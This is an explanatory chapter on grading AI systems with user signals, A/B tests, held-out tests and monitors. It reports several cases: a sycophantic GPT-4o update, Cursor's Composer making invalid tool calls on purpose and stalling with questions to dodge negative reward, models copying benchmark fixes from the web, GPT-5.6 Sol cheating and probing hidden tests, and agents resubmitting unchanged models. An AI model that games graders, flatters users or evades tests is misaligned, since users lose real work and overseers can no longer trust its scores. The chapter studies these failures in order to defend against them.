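An iteration loop can use real users' behaviour as a grader. Unlike a reviewer, the user who made a request knows what they wanted and may learn within minutes whether the result works. Users also make far more requests than any team could review. However, most behavioural signals measure quality only indirectly.

### What prepared tasks miss

Prepared tasks cover the situations that their writers thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes ChatGPT conversations that went wrong in other ways. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. The assistant's code removed the rows, and the user lost all the data. The mistake came to light only when the user ran the macro and complained. In another conversation, the assistant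 ended eight turns in a row with the same offer of further help. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a test that graded each answer separately would have passed them all.

The user is also the hardest part of a test to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that for Composer, the coding model in the code editor Cursor, the computer that runs the model's commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) reports that live experiments catch versions whose output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to developers.

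Live requests come without a correct answer to compare against, as Anthropic points out, so the team has to infer quality from what users do next.

### Six signals

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Crashes, timeouts and failed tool calls | Seconds | Misses wrong results that run without an error, and rises when users attempt harder work |
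| Reverted changes | Work that users undo or rewrite | Minutes to months | Users keep faults they haven't noticed, and discard good work when their plans change |
| Repeated requests | Answers that didn't settle the matter | Minutes | A follow-up may build on a good answer, and users who give up stop asking |
| Abandoned sessions | Users who leave before a task is complete | Minutes to hours | Users also leave when they have what they need |
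| Ratings | How much users liked an answer | Seconds to minutes | Few users rate answers, and a pleasing answer can beat an accurate one |
| Complaints | Faults that users bother to report | Hours to weeks | Sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe faults |

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor uses different alerts for two kinds of tool error. An error of unknown cause is always a bug in the harness, so an alert goes off when the rate of these errors passes a fixed threshold. Other errors are expected, such as when an agent tries to read a file that doesn't exist. A search timeout may be caused by a slow tool, or just by a huge codebase and a poor query. For expected errors, the alert compares the rate with a baseline for that tool and model, because models make mistakes at different rates.

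To measure quality, Cursor tracks what it calls the Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A longer interval gives more time for faults to appear, but also more time for people to change the code for unrelated reasons. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably did its job, whereas a pasted error report is a reliable sign that it didn't. This model is an LLM judge, so it needs the same calibration as any other.

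A signal can also shift because the users have changed. Cursor reports that more experienced developers accept agents' edits more often, by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience, while junior developers are more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. If a product attracts more senior developers, its agent's acceptance rate may rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

### Failures that users don't report

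*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimated how often users give no overt sign that a conversation has failed. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found failures in 63% of them. Of the conversations with failures, 79% contained no overt sign from the user that anything was wrong, 12% had visible failures, and 9% were mixed. A monitor that relies on complaints, corrections and angry language would therefore find about one failure in eight, or one in five if the mixed cases are included.

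Most often, these users simply left. Some had accepted a wrong answer from the model that was worded with complete confidence, and others had received a plausible answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so could not object in a later one. When users sent more than one message, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often. Nearly all their failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user replied to these answers.

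The labels are also uncertain. Opus 4.6 made the final classification from a summary of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", that three models had tagged beforehand, without reading the conversations themselves. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94% of the labels for type of failure, with a kappa of 0.84, but the two models could still both be wrong about what a silent user wanted.

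OpenAI looks for such failures in conversations where the user's sentiment gets worse. Sheahan had language models find these conversations, then work out whether something the assistant did could have caused the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The models also found some problems that the users apparently hadn't noticed.

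Searching only conversations where sentiment worsens can miss most violations, even when worsening sentiment doubles the odds of one. Suppose sentiment worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and violations occur in 8% of those and 4% of the rest. The search would find 8 violations and miss the 36 in the other 900 conversations. Sheahan uses sentiment only to decide where to look and doesn't train the model to improve sentiment.

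### Randomized comparison of two versions

If the share of users who complete a task rises from 60% to 62% in the week after a release, the release may not be the cause, because users may have brought easier tasks that week. A randomized comparison, or A/B test, rules this out by giving each version to a random half of the users over the same period. Each user normally stays with one version throughout, and one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together, so the analysis should count users rather than requests.

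The number of users needed for each version is approximately:

n = 16·p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the current completion rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting, both written as fractions. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, rounded up to 16 in the formula.

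With p at 0.60, a product with 2,000 new users a day would need the following:

| Change to detect | Users per version | Days to compare two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,500 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 10 |
| 1 point | 38,400 | 38 |

Halving the change quadruples the number of users. If completing the task takes a week, each test also lasts a week longer.

Experiments with real users are far too slow for grading every candidate. A harness search may produce 60 candidates. Testing each for a 2-point change from the current version would require 61 groups of 9,600 users, including one group for the current version, and would take almost ten months. Testing only three finalists against the current version would require 38,400 users and take 19 days.

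Testing fewer candidates also reduces false discoveries and harm to users. If all 60 candidates performed the same as the current version, we would still expect one or two to look significantly better by chance. A candidate that lowers the completion rate by 10 percentage points would cause 960 more failures among its 9,600 users. Cheaper graders should reject such candidates before users see them.

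Live experiments are most useful for questions that offline graders can't settle. Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations, saw a negligible difference in the agent's quality, and dropped the idea. Jain reports that Cursor also removed a code-search tool for some users and found that it mattered most for questions about large codebases. But an A/B test gives little evidence of why a version won, so someone still has to read transcripts.

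Adding users to a test doesn't make it more useful if it measures the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test of three versions of a chatbot, each with at least a million prompts. Two of the versions had been trained to earn "Love" reactions from users, one with a larger weight on that goal than the other. The version with the larger weight received more of these reactions, but it had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers discovered this by reading the responses.

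### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user feedback as a grader is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal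 probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The checks before release didn't stop it. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those tests included thumbs ratings, so training that raised the ratings could also improve the test results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI put the users' favourable response ahead of the testers' unease and released the update.

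The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

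OpenAI changed its release process so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try some models and give feedback. It also committed to announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

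This is OpenAI's own account. It gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings signal from the effects of the other changes. It also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't estimate how many good releases the new rule might delay. Still, a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

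### Training a coding tool on acceptances

Cursor trains two of its products on users' responses. The simpler one is Tab, which suggests the developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a basic version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is:

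0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewarding the acceptance rate itself would have encouraged the model to suggest only the most obvious edits.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and developers benefited mainly from having fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

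Composer does longer tasks, and its training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, and runs offline tests on the new version before releasing it. In an A/B test, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

The training also rewarded two ways of avoiding work. The first arose because Cursor discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call gets 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

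In the second, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions can help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

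Tab and Composer both received zero reward when they did nothing. This suits an autocomplete tool, because developers can keep typing without a suggestion, but not an agent that has been given a job. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and each attempted hack becomes a bug report. That depends on users noticing the hack. They will notice an agent that won't edit, but they may give good ratings to one that flatters them.

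The speed of the loop also limits which faults the reward can reflect. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that somebody discovers three months later has no effect on the version that introduced it.

### Coding activity and software that people use

Early signals usually measure activity, which can grow much faster than the results it is meant to produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Synchronous agents work alongside the developer, while asynchronous agents complete an assigned task on their own.

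| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,628 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148 |
| Projects contributed to | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 53 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | – | 30 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Only the commit total includes asynchronous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves and the study gives no release figure for them. Without those agents, commits still rose by 145%.

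Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have started at the beginning of a busy period. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. That is too small to explain the agents' effect on commits, though it is larger than the effect that either type of tool had on releases. In the same check, the increases at every stage were much smaller for non-AI tools than for AI tools.

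The researchers then looked at whether people used the additional software. Monthly new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New apps in Google Play and the Chrome Web Store also rose or stopped falling. But total use of each month's new apps during their first three months, measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two, was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

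The store figures have no comparison group, and they can't separate weak apps from good ones that nobody discovered. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use. The choice of measure still matters for a loop that improves a coding agent, because a team that counted commits would see a very large success, while one that counted downloads might see none. Downloads are closer to what the team wants, but they come months later and depend on marketing and competition as well as code. Counting work that passes review and is still in use some weeks later is a reasonable compromise.

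### How a live failure becomes a permanent test

Anthropic suggests starting a test set with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The bug tracker and support queue are good places to find them, and the failures that hurt users most should come first.

With the Excel macro, for example, the team saves the request and the spreadsheet, removes personal data, and decides what the assistant should have done, such as asking which cells to delete. It then writes a grader that fails any macro that destroys data the user didn't clearly ask to delete. The old version should fail this test and a reference solution should pass. As with the web-search tests, the team should also add the opposite task, in which the user clearly wants whole rows deleted. Both tasks then join the regression suite, which later versions must keep passing.

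Live monitoring can supply candidates for such tests automatically. At Cursor, a model searches the logs every week for errors that are new or have recently become more common, and opens or updates a ticket for each. Agents then start on many of the fixes.

A test set built from complaints contains too many of the failures that users notice and too few of the others. Suppose a product has 100 crashes and 400 wrong but plausible answers in a month. Users report 80% of the crashes and 5% of the wrong answers, so there are 80 reports of crashes and 20 of wrong answers. If each report becomes a test, crashes make up four-fifths of the tests but only a fifth of the failures. If a new version halves the crashes but produces 500 wrong answers, reports fall from 100 to 65 while failures rise from 500 to 550. A loop that selects versions by their score on those tests would favour the new version.

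CursorBench, Cursor's internal test set, draws on successful work instead. A tool takes code that the company's engineers have committed and finds the request that produced it, and the two become a task and its solution. Cursor replaces the tasks every few months as developers' habits change, and scores from different editions aren't comparable. This method probably has the opposite bias, because it leaves out requests that never led to usable code.

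Adding failures from a random sample of sessions to the test set brings in faults that nobody reported. If the team records each test's source, it can report results on these tests separately from results on tests built from complaints.

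## Keeping the grader independent of what it grades

Any grader, including a test built from a real failure, is useful only while a candidate can't raise its score without doing better work. A grader can lose this independence in three ways. The candidate may be able to read or change the grader, for instance by editing a test file or the script that records the score. It may find the answers in files near the task or on the web. Or the loop may report the score it used to pick the winner, which inflates the result even if no candidate cheats.

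Tampering with the grader, looking up answers and exploiting a loosely worded rubric are all forms of reward hacking. The first two become easier as agents get better with tools, because an agent that can search a codebase for the cause of a bug can also search it for the tests.

### Separating the workspace from the tests

The basic safeguard is to keep the tests outside the agent's workspace, meaning the files and programs it can reach during a trial. When the agent finishes, the loop copies its work into a clean environment, adds the tests and runs them there. Anything else the agent changed, such as a library or a configuration file, is not copied. Starting every trial from a clean copy also removes traces of earlier trials that an agent could exploit.

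Hidden tests can still leak. Tests have to run the candidate's code, and code that runs in the same process as the tests may be able to read them or alter their results. Running the candidate's code under a different account from the program that holds the tests and writes the score reduces this risk. Feedback between attempts can also reveal the tests. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a task's hidden tests.

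In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train other models and gave only the evaluator's account permission to read the held-out data. The agents submitted each trained model and got back aggregate scores. Even an aggregate score carries some information, so an agent that submits hundreds of versions can gradually fit tests it has never seen.

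Isolation doesn't help if the tests accept wrong work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found them for 28.5% of the tasks. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored about 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Weak tests also pass honest mistakes, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were exploiting the tests. But running a search like Rajan's before the loop starts can identify tasks to repair or leave out.

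### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When a benchmark consists of bugs that public projects have already fixed, an agent may be able to look up the fixes. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), published by Cursor in June 2026, reports an audit of how often this happens. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its "Max" setting. The auditor saw the problem and the transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs, and in the project's version history, which came with the task, in 9%.

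Cursor then closed both routes and ran the benchmark again. It replaced the version history with a single snapshot, restoring the original history only for scoring, and blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access (%) | Closed access (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
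| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, but it might have passed many of those tasks without it. Those runs covered about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), yet the model's score fell by only 14 points when access was closed. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, the model could still pass about three-quarters of them. Datacurve, another company that examined the benchmark, found that Opus 4.6 had read the fix from the version history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores*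 (2026). In Cursor's test, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro when it could no longer read the fix this way.

Retrieval distorted comparisons between models more seriously. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 with closed access. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from ninth to last of the 18 configurations listed.

Part of the drop in the closed-access scores may reflect the loss of legitimate help, because an agent without the web also loses documentation that a developer would normally read. Closing access also can't remove fixes that a model memorized in training. The size of the drop depends on the prompt, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent. Cursor has an interest in the result because it offers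 its private CursorBench as a better kind of test, although its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from the task files, which closes one route. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues isolated four routes around the constraints of SWE-Bench Pro, according to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). New tasks with unpublished solutions are a more general remedy, because an agent can't remember or look up an answer that nobody has posted. This protection lasts only until the solutions, or transcripts that contain them, reach the web.

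### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reading transcripts can reveal hacks that isolation didn't prevent, but the team must then decide how to score them. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

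| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same trials. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures skill at finding loopholes as well as skill at the task. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

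The choice also affects the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

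An improvement loop shouldn't count detected cheating as success, because that would select for more cheating. Discarding the attempts is also risky, because a model can learn to get its failures discarded, as Composer did with invalid tool calls. If training counts them as failures, it still rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. It is safer to repair the environment so that the cheat no longer works, and to keep at least one monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward.

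METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### When the selection score and the held-out score diverge

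A held-out grader checks the loop without guiding it. If the score used for selection keeps rising and the held-out score doesn't, the loop is probably improving something other than quality. The gains are more informative than the levels, because one set of tasks may be harder. Suppose the selection score rises from 60% to 80% while the held-out score rises from 50% to 52%. The initial ten-point gap may reflect difficulty, but its growth to 28 points needs another explanation.

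Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run for a coding model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking and soon found and fixed the exploit.

Each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, which range from parsers to operating-system kernels, has both visible tests and hidden tests that simulate real use, so results on the two can be compared. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every frontier model did about as well as possible on the visible tests but systematically failed hidden ones. One program was a 2,900-line table of memorized test cases.

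Luck or a difference between the two sets of tasks can also cause a gap. A team can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the winner's score falls on new tasks of the same kind under the same grader, the loop has fitted its old tasks or picked a lucky candidate. If the score doesn't fall on the new tasks but a more trusted grader rejects the same work, the candidate is exploiting a weakness in the original grader.

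A small gap between two graders' scores doesn't prove independence, because both graders may have the same weakness. The GPT-4o update had this problem, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted in both training and the A/B tests.

A held-out grader also becomes less independent each time it influences a choice. If a team uses it to pick between finalists, the winner's curse applies to its scores as well, and the team needs another set of tasks to report an unbiased result.

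### Does evolutionary search find better algorithms?

The EvoTrace dataset, which Pelleriti and colleagues built from their 121 recorded searches, includes programming contest problems with two sets of tests. The public tests guided the search, and the contest's private tests gave an independent score. The researchers rescored the best programs from 30 combinations of search framework and problem. In 9 of them, both scores improved by the end of the search. In another 9, the public score improved but the private score got worse, and in the other 12 the private score didn't change. The published tables aren't fully consistent, so these counts are approximate.

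Six of the nine losses were between 1 and 69 points on the contest's rating scale, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The framework alone didn't determine the result. On the problem where ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points, OpenEvolve gained 1,606. A rising public score was therefore weak evidence of a better program.

In mathematical tasks such as packing circles tightly, a better result is a real improvement even if it comes from adjusting a few constants rather than from a new algorithm. To separate the effect of tuning from that of new algorithms, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches, left their algorithms unchanged, and tuned a handful of constants in each with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials. With 24 evaluations per program, tuning matched or beat the final result of the whole search in 13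 of 15 comparisons. In one case, the full search scored 0.521, while tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

The search had still found the algorithms that the researchers tuned, but much of its later work seems to have been an inefficient way to choose constants. Most often, it edited constants, although replacing part of the algorithm or bringing in an outside library was more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend publishing a tuned baseline for mathematical results and a private score for contest problems.

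### What guided and what checked the automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' study used separate measures to guide the loop and to check it. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would rid small open models of ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). Each fault had its own set of measures.

| Measure | Role in the main experiments |
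|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Guided the agents, who knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores but not the test questions |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following | Gate that rejected methods that clearly damaged the model |
| One held-out benchmark | Checked the leading method, and helped the researchers choose one of the top methods for further tests |
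| Petri audits, in which one model invents adversarial conversations and a judge scores the worst behaviour | Final check, with no part in any choice |

For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and in the Petri audits the chosen method beat it on almost every fault. The audits are better evidence than the benchmark scores that the agents were optimizing, but they aren't fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged them, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that devised the methods.

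Using several benchmarks at once was important. When a team of agents optimized against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

Even with several benchmarks, the top scores may have overstated progress. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for deception, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. One near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with 7.8 near the bottom, 2.5 near the middle and 2.1 for the winner. Four audited methods per fault are too few to tell whether the agents were fitting the benchmarks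 in the upper half of the leaderboard or the small models had little room left to improve.

The gate also passed all ten winning methods even though instruction-following got worse for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They passed because, with 200 test items, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear damage.

A monitor that read the transcripts afterwards caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. One rerun reached the top three. A loop can prevent this by returning the original score whenever it receives the same model again. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

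In later experiments, Petri instead supplied the score that the agents optimized. In one run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version got 48.0, but a gate rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Without the gate, the loop would have chosen a less helpful model and reported more than twice the gain in safety.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That attempt was chosen using Petri, and the 65% also came from Petri, so it is less trustworthy than the audit results in the main experiments.

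The comparison with human researchers has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the agents could test and revise their methods, and their 85% is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts on benchmarks they were optimizing for. The human researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the upward bias and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

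These checks all rely on benchmarks or audits that can detect the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research where such measures are unreliable, automated work may look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If the held-out grader misses the same errors, it will confirm the false result.

### StrongDM's software factory

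StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, relies more than most companies on automated grading. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says its AI team adopted rules that people must not write or review code. According to StrongDM's blog, people define what the software should do, the scenarios it must handle and its constraints. Agents then write, test and revise the code until it converges.

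The scenarios take the place of code review. Each describes a user's task from start to finish, and language models judge the result, according to a summary on daily.dev. samsen-knowledge's *Software Factory paradigm* adds that StrongDM stores them outside the codebase, as a holdout set, so the agents can't cheat. The company measures "satisfaction", the estimated share of observed runs that succeed, instead of a pass or fail. Agents have built working imitations of services such as Okta and Slack, so tests can run without the real services' usage limits.

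A success rate suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but it can hide the failures that matter most. If 970 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the success rate is 97% whether the other 30 loaded slowly or let a former employee into a private system. For security software, some scenarios should therefore be gates, which the software must pass whatever its overall success rate.

Keeping the scenarios outside the code protects them from tampering, but it doesn't make them a held-out grader. If the agents revise their work until satisfaction is high enough, satisfaction is a selection score, and an independent check would need further scenarios that play no part in development. The imitated services are another possible source of shared error. If agents misunderstand how Okta behaves, they may build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation, and the test will pass.

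Willison (2026) saw a demonstration of the method and wrote about it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*. He was most interested in the ban on human review, and asked how it could be sensible when language models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that the team, which treats review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard, builds security infrastructure. These concerns are reasons for doubt, but they don't show that the software is faulty.

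StrongDM's claims still need outcome data. The most useful data would be the rate of defects and security flaws that outside experts find in this software, compared with the rate in similar software that people have reviewed. Experts could also grade a random sample of the runs that the language models judged, to estimate the false-pass rate behind the satisfaction score. A fair comparison would have to match budgets. McCarthy's guideline is to spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, and a team with human reviewers could also spend that money on more testing.

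## Combining graders within a budget

The more trusted a grader is, the more each verdict usually costs. When a loop produces thousands of candidates, cheap graders have to do most of the grading, and the few expensive verdicts have to be reserved for selected candidates.

### What a verdict costs

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. At median wages that costs $86, which they think underestimates the market price of such experts. GPT-5 wrote its drafts 90 times faster than experts did the tasks, but the estimated speed gain fell to 1.12 times once an expert had to review each draft and redo the task whenever the draft lost to human work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that even instant drafts couldn't make this workflow more than about 3.7 times as fast as an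 unaided expert, because review takes 27% as long as the task.

Simpler reviews cost less. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labelling one record of an agent's work costs between $9.20 and $38 in two existing benchmarks, at $20 an hour.

Language-model judges are far cheaper than human graders. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) used four models to grade 23 students' notebooks, which combined code, plots and written analysis. Grading a notebook against the rubric cost $0.02 to $0.16, depending on the model. The instructors estimated that grading the class by hand would take 10 hours, or about 26 minutes per student. They still reviewed every score before release, so the models saved them less than 10 hours.

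Short questions cost even less. In *GenScale* (2026), which tests whether objects in generated images have the right relative size, each judgement cost between a third of a cent and about one cent. Hosted models in *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of judges for very long videos, cost between 0.7 and 13 cents per pair.

The table combines these prices with illustrative ones, which are marked with an asterisk. The price for a tool-using judge comes from Rajasekaran's evaluator at Anthropic, which used a music program in a browser before grading it.

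| Grader | Cost per verdict | Delay | Main error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $0.01* | Seconds to minutes* | Miss faults that nobody wrote a test for, and reject valid work in an unexpected form | Every candidate |
| Rubric-based judge | $0.02–0.16 per notebook (Hajizada and colleagues) | 1–5 minutes for 23 notebooks | Credits content that is vague or missing | Open-ended work that passes the tests |
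| Tool-using judge | About $3.50 per pass (Rajasekaran) | Minutes to an hour* | Overlooks faults in complex work | Apps and documents whose faults appear only in use |
| Expert review | $86 per task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes of work, plus days of waiting* | Experts disagree with one another | Calibrating judges and approving releases |
| User experiment | $5,000 per comparison* | Days or weeks (Anthropic) | Measures behaviour, which may not reflect quality | Choosing between a few finalists |

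The prices are for different kinds of work, so only the large differences between rows mean much. A team should measure its own costs on a few dozen candidates.

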